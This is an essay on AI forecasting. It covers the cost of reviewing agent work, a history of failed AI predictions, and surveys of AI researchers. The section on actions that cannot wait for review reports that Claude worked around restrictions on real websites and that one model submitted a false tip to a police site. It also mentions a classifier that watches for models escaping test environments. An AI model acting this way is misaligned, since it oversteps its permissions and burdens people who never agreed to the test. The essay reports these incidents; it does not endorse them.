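1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose engineers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The whole job becomes about 1.6 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the job would be only about 1.7 times faster, because the other 60% of the work would remain.

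Extra code can also add to the work left for humans. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at the company. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

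The same constraint affects people who don't program. By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They evidently can't read it all and do the rest of their jobs, so they have to choose what to check.

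Usage data show how people make that choice. A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They stepped in when something looked wrong instead of approving every action.

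Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and 73% of them appeared to have a human in the loop. The proportion was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for very simple ones (87%), perhaps because approving each of several hundred steps is impractical. A model made these judgments from partial information, so they may be too high or too low. The Claude Code figures probably overstate how much people supervise agents overall, because they cover only interactive sessions and leave out agents that run on a schedule or inside other software. They also predate the leading models of late 2026.

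### When does an agent save time?

Whether an agent is worth using depends on how long its work takes to check and how much its failures cost. If it saves h hours per task, checking takes c hours, and a failure, which has probability q, takes r hours to repair, then the average gain per task is:

net gain = h − c − q·r

Suppose one part of the currency change would take an engineer five hours by hand. Briefing the agent and waiting for it takes one hour, so h is 4. Checking the work takes an hour, and repairing a failure takes ten hours because the engineer has to work out what the agent did before fixing it.

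| Agent | h | c | q | r | Net gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on one task in ten | 4 | 1 | 10% | 10 | 2 hours |
| Fails on four tasks in ten | 4 | 1 | 40% | 10 | −1 hour |
| Fails on four in ten, but needs no briefing or waiting | 5 | 1 | 40% | 10 | 0 hours |
| Fails on one in ten, and nobody checks | 4 | 0 | 10% | 60 | −2 hours |

The agent breaks even when its failure rate, q, equals (h − c)/r, which is 30% here. An agent that fails 40% of the time would waste an hour per task, and even if it worked instantly, the shop would only break even. Cutting the failure rate to 10% at the original speed would save two hours per task. Extra speed can never save more than the time the job used to take, but a failure can waste many times that.

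The last row assumes that a mistake takes 60 hours to fix once it reaches customers. An hour's checking avoids 50 of those hours whenever the agent has failed, so checking saves time on average if q is above 1/50, or 2%. Below that, the shop would save time by releasing the work unchecked. If an undetected mistake took 5,000 hours to fix, as a serious accounting error might, checking would be worthwhile unless failures were rarer than about one in 5,000. These figures assume that the reviewer catches every failure. If a less careful reviewer misses some, checking saves less time and an unreliable agent is more dangerous to use.

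Agents would need less human work if they could detect their own failures, because people could check only the doubtful results. Rabanser and colleagues found little progress on this in general-assistant tasks, so for now reviewers have to check the correct results too.

### Actions that can't wait for a review

The formula assumes that someone can inspect the result before it does harm, but an agent with internet access can do harm while producing it. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

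In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *Fortune* and *The Business Times*. Anthropic described the impact of the incidents as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

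Permissions can block this kind of action before it happens, whereas a careful reading of the agent's final report comes too late. The tip had already gone to the police, and people who had never agreed to the test had to deal with it. The shop might let an agent edit a copy of its code freely but require a person's approval before it issues a refund or emails a customer. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000, some of which may have been simulated.

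Software can do part of this supervision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. One employee can then oversee many more agents than they could by watching each one, but someone still has to decide what the classifier should block and what to do after an alert.

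### A lasting bottleneck, or the next work to be automated?

Some evidence suggests that human work will limit agents for a long time. Review became the constraint at Anthropic as soon as code took little effort to write, and faster agents will produce more to review. People still make most planning decisions, and the most experienced users step in more often than less experienced ones. A better model would not change who is legally responsible for a shop's accounts.

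But people have also been giving up this work quickly. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3. Across all users, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. The longest turns grew steadily longer instead of jumping with each new model, which Anthropic takes as a sign that models could already work with more autonomy than people allowed them. If so, some of the remaining supervision comes from habit and caution, and could disappear without any technical advance.

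Anthropic has also begun to publish how much of its own research is automated. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that companies report how much of their AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the companies divide their computing power. Anthropic's graph shows the share of research and development tasks at each level of automation over time. Lifland and colleagues extended the trend and got a date of late 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

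That extrapolation could err in either direction. It leaves out any speed-up from automation itself, which would bring the date forward. But the last remaining tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate, and a list of today's tasks omits new ones that automation creates, such as monitoring agents. The data also come from a single company that sells the agents, and outsiders can check the data only to a limited extent. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

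People will probably keep doing some of this work longer than the rest. Finding context, building scaffolds and checking code are skilled tasks whose results someone can evaluate, so developers can train models to do them, and already use models for parts of all three. Setting a business's goals, granting authority and accepting liability depend on owners and laws as well as ability. People may keep doing these for decades without slowing agents much, because a manager can set a goal in an hour that keeps agents busy for a month. The limit on agents is the number of human hours each piece of work requires, which can become very small without reaching zero.

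### Why adoption comes later than ability

A forecaster who ignores this work will tend to expect adoption too early. METR's best-known figure is the 50% horizon, but the shop would lose two hours per task with an agent that fails half the time (4 − 1 − 5). At the agent's 80% horizon, the shop would save one hour per task (4 − 1 − 2). With horizons doubling every 4.3 months, the 80% horizon would reach a month of work about ten months after the 50% horizon did. If these hours grew in proportion to the length of the job, a forecast based on the 50% horizon would be at least some months too early.

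The delay is longer if adoption means using agents without checking their work, which made sense for the shop only at 98% reliability. Under the half-life model, the 98% horizon is about 1/34 of the 50% horizon, so it would reach a given task length about five doublings, or 22 months, after the 50% horizon does. On METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview, the gap would be about 28 months. Both estimates extend the curves well beyond the success rates METR reports, and better automatic checking would shorten the delay.

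Companies also need time to change how they work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, so counting only job losses could miss much of the effect. The study did not include companies that had not adopted Claude, many of which are probably further behind.

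People can adopt agents early, even unreliable ones, where mistakes are easy to find and undo. If repairing a failure took the shop one hour instead of ten, an agent that failed half the time would still save two and a half hours per task. Programming is close to this case, because automatic tests find many faults quickly and developers can restore the previous version. In early 2026, programming accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample, while no other field made up more than a few percent. A forecaster who expects law, medicine or finance to adopt agents as quickly as programming did is assuming that mistakes in those fields will be as easy to find and undo.

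## How did predictions from the 1950s to the 2010s turn out?

The first people to forecast AI reasoned from what a few early programs could do, since they had no trends to extrapolate or agents whose work they could time. Several of the field's founders concluded that human-level machines were a decade or a generation away.

### The founders' forecasts

In a 1957 talk, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics found beautiful. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Dreyfus (1965) traced Simon's confidence to a program Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook by using rules of thumb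 instead of trying every possibility. They thought people solved problems in much the same way, so the method should carry over to other fields. In 1958 they wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence".

Their evidence for chess was a program they had not finished debugging. In October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. According to AGIRecord, a website that collects failed forecasts, the best chess programs of 1968 were still well below master level. No computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997, forty years after Simon predicted it would happen within ten.

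Simon's best-known forecast is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found it in a text from 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs where they had the greatest advantage over machines, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. So he was not predicting mass unemployment. His technical claim was still badly wrong, because no machine in 1980 could do most human work at any price.

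Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He based this on what programs had begun to do, including playing games, learning to play them, solving abstract mathematical problems and handling ordinary sentences. But the programs worked only on small, carefully simplified problems. A generation later, in the 1990s, computers still could not hold a sensible conversation.

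A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed an even bolder forecast to Minsky: a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The article is unreliable in other ways. Its author, Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a Stanford robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach said many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky later recalled agreeing with a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that estimate before 1981. The 1967 forecast is much better evidence of what Minsky believed, because he published it himself.

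In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected an explosion of machine intelligence in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine that far surpasses any person in 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 forecast. Even this wider range was too narrow, since no such machine existed by 2004.

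### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

Dreyfus noticed that AI projects tended to start with a dramatic success on easy problems and then stall. Machine translation researchers quickly built automatic dictionaries, but after ten years and about $16 million of US government money, they still had no general way to choose a word's right meaning from context. Chess programs had also hardly improved in years.

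Dreyfus explained the pattern by how people think. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended without checking every piece, and only then works through the possible moves. A reader works out the meanings of a sentence and its words together, using each to settle the other. Dreyfus argued that nobody could write such abilities down as a complete set of rules, and that a program would have to ignore facts that might matter or examine so many that it never finished.

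This explained well why the methods of the 1960s would fail at language and at recognising objects. Muehlhauser judged the critique largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". In chess, however, Dreyfus inferred what a machine would need from how people play. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking six moves ahead means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. He took this growth as a sign that programs were close to their limit. But computers got faster and programmers found better ways to skip hopeless moves, until search beat human insight. A program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology defeated Dreyfus in 1967, and Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second.

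Dreyfus also concluded that a machine able to handle everyday ambiguity could not be a digital computer. Language models run on digital computers, though they learn from examples how to use context instead of following hand-written rules, much as his criticism would suggest. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of his time. If that is what he meant here, he was mostly right about the methods. His forecast that "the boundary is near" still failed, because he mistook a few years without progress for a permanent limit. Simon had made a similar mistake when he extrapolated from a few early successes.

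### Were the optimists typical?

Most early AI papers gave no date for human-level machines, so the famous forecasts may not represent what the field believed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked him "how long do we have to wait?"

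The best evidence about ordinary researchers is a poll, reported by Donald Michie in 1973, of when 67 British and American computer scientists expected computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human. In Muehlhauser's version of the results, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. (Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give somewhat different figures as percentages, but these add up to 62 and are probably numbers of people.) The choices were crude and did not subdivide the range from 20 to 50 years.

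In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) pointed out that almost three quarters of these forecasts had not yet turned out wrong. The 50-year forecasts came due in 2022. Few people would say that AI had reached adult human level by then, so nearly six in ten respondents were too optimistic. This record is poor but far better than the founders', and the largest group of respondents chose the most cautious answer available.

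Muehlhauser concluded that enthusiasm for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Afterwards, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. A second boom in the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. One of them configured computer orders and saved its owner an estimated $40 million a year. Researchers coined "AI winter" in 1984 to warn that expectations had again grown too high. The common claim that AI researchers have promised human-level machines in every decade is therefore based mostly on one period and a few people.

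### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, made the first systematic study of past AI predictions. Two researchers had searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. About a third of the dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A date in that range makes the work seem relevant now, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it.

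The paper also reported that expert and non-expert predictions fell in that range at similar rates, 21 of 62 for experts and 13 of 33 for non-experts. This comparison was mistaken because, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or something else, such as a model. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and four other people appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by occupation.

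| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Although the groups are small, people who had chosen to work on AGI clearly expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. The AGI researchers may have known more about the subject, or may have chosen it because they already thought the work would succeed soon.

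Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 failed predictions looked much like the whole collection, and inferred that newer ones probably shared the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predicted AI, one in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three 10-year ones, two 20-year ones and one 30-year one. Half the failures are 10-year predictions, although these make up a third of the total. Predictions with short timelines fail first, so the failed ones should have shorter timelines on average than the full set. If they don't, the older and newer predictions must have differed.

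Predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead, which suggests that forecasters learned little from the passing years. But it can be reasonable to keep giving the same number of years. Someone who always gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in the next year will always have a median estimate of 20 years away. That person should become less sure of the 3.4% as years pass without AI, because at that rate the chance of 60 years without it is only one in eight.

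All six public predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, but Michie's respondents were considerably more cautious. In later data too, surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. People who volunteer a date seem to be more optimistic than those who answer a survey.

### Radiology: from one task to a whole job

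By the 2010s, forecasters had more impressive systems to reason from. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research group had transformed image recognition in 2012, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones, even though regulators have approved hundreds of AI products for the field. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to an article that year by Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

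Part of the error was treating image reading as one task. A program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays may miss a broken rib, and programs often do worse on images from hospitals that weren't in their training data. A radiologist has to interpret whatever appears on the scan, including conditions too rare to supply many training examples.

The larger error was to treat reading images as the whole job. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. By Amdahl's law, even instant and perfect interpretation would make them at most about 1.6 times as productive (1/0.64). Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists if the number of scans stayed the same, but demand for scans has grown. Hinton was right that software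 would become good at many kinds of image reading, but someone who followed his advice in 2016 would have missed a well-paid career.

### Driverless cars: from average performance to rare cases

Driverless cars came later than predicted, and a similar gap between task and job can't explain the delay, because a taxi driver's job is mostly driving. In 2016, Ford said it would have a mass-produced car without a steering wheel or pedals in a ride service by 2021. John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that year that most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars by 2021. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised a drive across the United States without human control in 2017 and a million robotaxis in 2020. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists Zimmer's forecast and both of Musk's as failures.

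The technology did arrive in a limited form. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By early 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in several US cities. That is a success, but a small part of the market that Zimmer had expected self-driving cars to dominate by 2021. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024.

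Forecasters had seen self-driving prototypes drive well for long stretches and assumed that little work remained. But a car can perform almost perfectly on average and still be too dangerous for ordinary roads, and a flawless demonstration of a few thousand miles is almost no evidence of how often it would kill someone. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each road death. A car with the same death rate, r per mile, has a probability of e^(−rm) of driving m miles without a death. This falls to 5% at about 3/r miles, so a company needs that many miles without a death to be 95% confident that its car is no more deadly than a human driver. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that this came to 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars driving day and night more than twelve years.

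Rare situations are also hard because sensible rules can fail in them. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks.

Companies partly solve the problem of rare cases by having people help the cars remotely. When a Waymo car cannot determine whether a lane is closed, for example, it can send a question to a remote worker. The worker answers or suggests a route, but the car still drives itself. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, one worker could support about 33 cars, but only if the requests were evenly spread.

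A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said its driverless cars were programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes requested confirmation from a person. So many requests came in at once that replies were delayed, cars blocked streets and the company suspended its service. An average rate of human help can therefore understate how many people a service needs on its worst day. Removing the driver had also turned out to be easier than removing human supervision, and the forecasts of 2016 rarely distinguished between the two.

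### Why a list of misses can't give an error rate

Keenable's list contains 44 missed predictions by 30 people, and only two of the predictions were too pessimistic. A prediction had to miss its deadline to get onto the list, so the list can't show how often AI forecasts are wrong or too early. The error rate would be 88% if people had made 50 comparable predictions and 4.4% if they had made 1,000, and nobody knows how many they made. The list also counts six statements by Musk, some of which may share the same mistaken assumption.

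Cautious forecasts are harder to find. MIRI, the research institute behind the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used, suspected that people who thought AI was close were more likely to publish predictions. After AI Impacts removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, 65 predictions were left. Muehlhauser traced 46 of them to three groups: five early AI scientists, 18 members of a close-knit circle of futurists, and 23 people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. Some early sceptics said that AI was impossible and gave no date, so they don't appear on graphs of predicted dates, as *AI timeline predictions* notes. Other forecasts are too vague to score. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found this problem throughout old long-range forecasts.

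The record is also biased because AGI has not yet arrived. Every predicted arrival date that has passed was therefore too early, but forecasts that are too late can't be identified until AGI arrives. If it arrived in 2030, everyone who had predicted 2060 would also be wrong, and the record would look much less one-sided.

To measure fairly how often forecasters were wrong, someone has to ask a whole group the same question in advance and keep all the answers. Michie's poll came close to this, so the answers from its 67 respondents are better evidence about the early field than a much longer list of famous quotations.

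## What have surveys of AI researchers predicted, and how accurate were they?

Until the 2010s, few others followed Michie in asking a whole group the same question and keeping every answer. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did so in 2012 and 2013, and the research project AI Impacts has since surveyed AI researchers four times with nearly identical questions. Nobody can yet score the dates these researchers gave for human-level AI, but AI Impacts also asked about dozens of narrower tasks, many of which AI can now do.

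### The dates researchers gave

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI and its impacts, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. The median answers gave a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075 that machines could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. The most-cited authors put the 50% chance at 2050, as did 35 people at another conference in 2011. The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 respondents, so the overall date depended heavily on people who had chosen to take an interest in AGI.

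AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by writing to every author it could reach who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. It used two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and six venues in 2023. It also asked about a harder milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Milestone | Year with a 50% chance |
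|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | HLMI | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,714 answered this question | HLMI | 2047 |

The predicted date for HLMI hardly changed in the six years to 2022. Over the next year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, it became 13 years earlier. Surveying researchers from more venues doesn't seem to explain the change, since Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

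Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates moved earlier by one year on average, and 11 moved later. If researchers had based their HLMI dates on the tasks HLMI involves, the shifts for HLMI and for the tasks should have been more similar. They may instead have been reacting to a general impression that the field had sped up.

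AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Another team surveyed researchers in 2019 but changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* treats much of that team's data as not comparable.

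### How the wording changes the date

In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when HLMI would arrive and others when labor would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116. The gap was wider in the 2022 survey, where the dates were 2060 and 2164.

Since the two milestones should arrive at nearly the same time, most of this gap probably comes from how people understood the questions. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first had to answer extra questions about when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a robot performing surgery may give a later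 date for everything else. Respondents may also have considered physical work only if their question mentioned "occupations", or have given a date for when employers would adopt the machines. Nobody has established which explanation is right.

The form in which respondents answer also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the years in which the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance that the milestone would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In the 2023 survey, the first form gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and the second by 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weighted both equally, which produced the published date of 2047.

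This effect can't explain the change since 2022, because even the form that gave later dates gave an earlier one than the previous year's combined forecast. But it does show that the exact year means little. A newspaper could have correctly quoted 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 from the same survey.

### From three answers to one headline

AI Impacts turns each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability into a full forecast by fitting a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. Such a curve often can't pass through all three points. For example, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers for full automation of labor in the 2016 survey were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. A gamma curve that passes through the first two points reaches 90% after about 176 years instead of 200. The fitted curve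 is therefore a compromise, and it may not match any of the respondent's three answers exactly.

AI Impacts then averages the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 35% and 20%. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the headline date. The middle answer is 35%, so using it instead of the average would give a later date. If the answers were 80%, 65% and 5%, the average would still be 50%, but the middle answer would give an earlier date.

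The headline date is especially unstable when respondents disagree strongly. If half were certain of 2035 and half of 2085, the average probability would stay at 50% for the fifty years in between, and one extra respondent would determine which of the two years became the headline date.

In 2024 Tom Adamczewski reconsidered these choices in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. He recommended reporting two points on the curve instead of a single median. He combined the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations into a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The better-known result from that survey was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Including the answers about occupations makes sense if the two milestones are the same event, but it also includes whatever misunderstanding made those answers so late.

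### Scoring the narrower forecasts

AI Impacts counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not any chose to. For each task, the table gives the date by which the survey predicted an even chance of feasibility, rounded to a year, and what has happened since.

| Task | Survey | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | Programs were still losing to people after 2019 |
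| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2020 | Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | No robot had done so by 2022 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, working from video of the screen | 2016 | 2022 | AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019, but did not work from video |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | Achieved for major languages by about 2023 |
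| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | 2016 | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | GPT-4 could do so in 2023 |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | Coding agents could do so by 2026 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | Achieved by 2026 |
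| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 beat the top human score on a past paper in 2025 |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Achieved in September 2026 |

The writer Scott Alexander checked the 2016 forecasts before most of AI's advances in mathematics. He found that six were too early and six were too late, which suggests that the group had no particular bias. There are now two reasons to be less confident in that conclusion.

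First, it is harder to be sure that a forecast was too early than that it was too late. A working system proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that no large laboratory tried. Few companies would spend millions of dollars on a system that plays Angry Birds, for example. Some of the six forecasts that looked too early may therefore have been right by AI Impacts' definition.

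Second, an early check could hardly include the forecasts that were furthest off. In 2016 researchers expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants in 2050. AI did so after Alexander's check, and only then was it clear that the forecast was too late. Later evidence has added several misses of twenty years or more, and in each case the forecast date was too late.

The errors also depend on the kind of task, which an average error would hide. Researchers predicted dates that were too early for laundry folding, right or a few years too late for language and simple programming, and decades too late for mathematics.

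The repeated surveys reflected some of the progress. By 2023 respondents expected a Putnam-winning system within ten years, down from 34 years in 2016. But AI Impacts kept every old task in its list, including some that AI could arguably do already, so the survey partly measured how well respondents knew the current state of the field. They had often worked in one area of the field for only a few years, with a median of five.

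### Why were researchers so wrong about mathematics?

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median date in the December 2024 survey for solving a problem of Millennium Prize standing was about 2054. The Millennium Prizes offer a million dollars for each of seven famous problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 with a computer-checked proof. An AI-assisted proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November.

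Respondents had predicted a wait of about thirty years, but the solution came after 21 months. Someone whose median was thirty years, and who thought the chance of a solution was the same each year, would have given it only about a 4% chance of coming so soon. A second prize problem was solved two months later, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the error can't be explained by one problem happening to be easier than it looked. These successes share a cause, though, so they don't count as hundreds of separate forecasting failures.

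More surprisingly, the forecast had been getting worse. Respondents in 2023 gave a date of 2050 for this task, and respondents in 2024 gave a date about four years later, even though AI had improved a great deal at mathematics in between. The difference may be partly noise.

The researchers had some excuse. Language models that reason at length before answering were only months old in December 2024, and few people had seen how far reinforcement learning could take them. People had solved one of the seven problems in 24 years, so 30 years would have been a sensible guess for a machine that worked like one more good mathematician.

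But mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can check a formal proof. A developer can also run a huge number of attempts at a hard problem and discard the failures. Respondents seem to have ranked tasks largely by how hard they are for people. In 2023 AI Impacts asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. They named computing and mathematical jobs, the category closest to their own work, 91 times, more than any other category. They named management 49 times.

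Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, later made the same mistake with more evidence available. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in the FrontierMath benchmark, and problems that require a new idea. He also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

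Todd made that error partly because he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A score that doubles at regular intervals goes from 2% to 64% in five steps. Someone who saw only the first step and expected two more points each time would predict 12%. AI researchers who looked at the very low scores of 2024 could easily have made the same mistake, though nobody asked them how they reached their dates.

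In 2023 respondents expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 2045 and HLMI to arrive two years later, so they evidently saw advanced mathematics as one of the last abilities machines would acquire. AI proved such theorems about 19 years early. If HLMI also came 19 years early, it would arrive in 2028. But respondents also expected robots to wire a new house five years before AI proved publishable theorems, and robots still can't wire one. Respondents got the order wrong as well as the dates, so success in mathematics is good evidence that AI will soon do other reasoning that a computer can check, but much weaker evidence that it will soon do an electrician's work.

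### Will current methods be enough?

Another survey is often quoted as evidence that researchers doubt AGI is near. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics, for a report on the future of the field. AAAI (2025) found that 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would lead to AGI.

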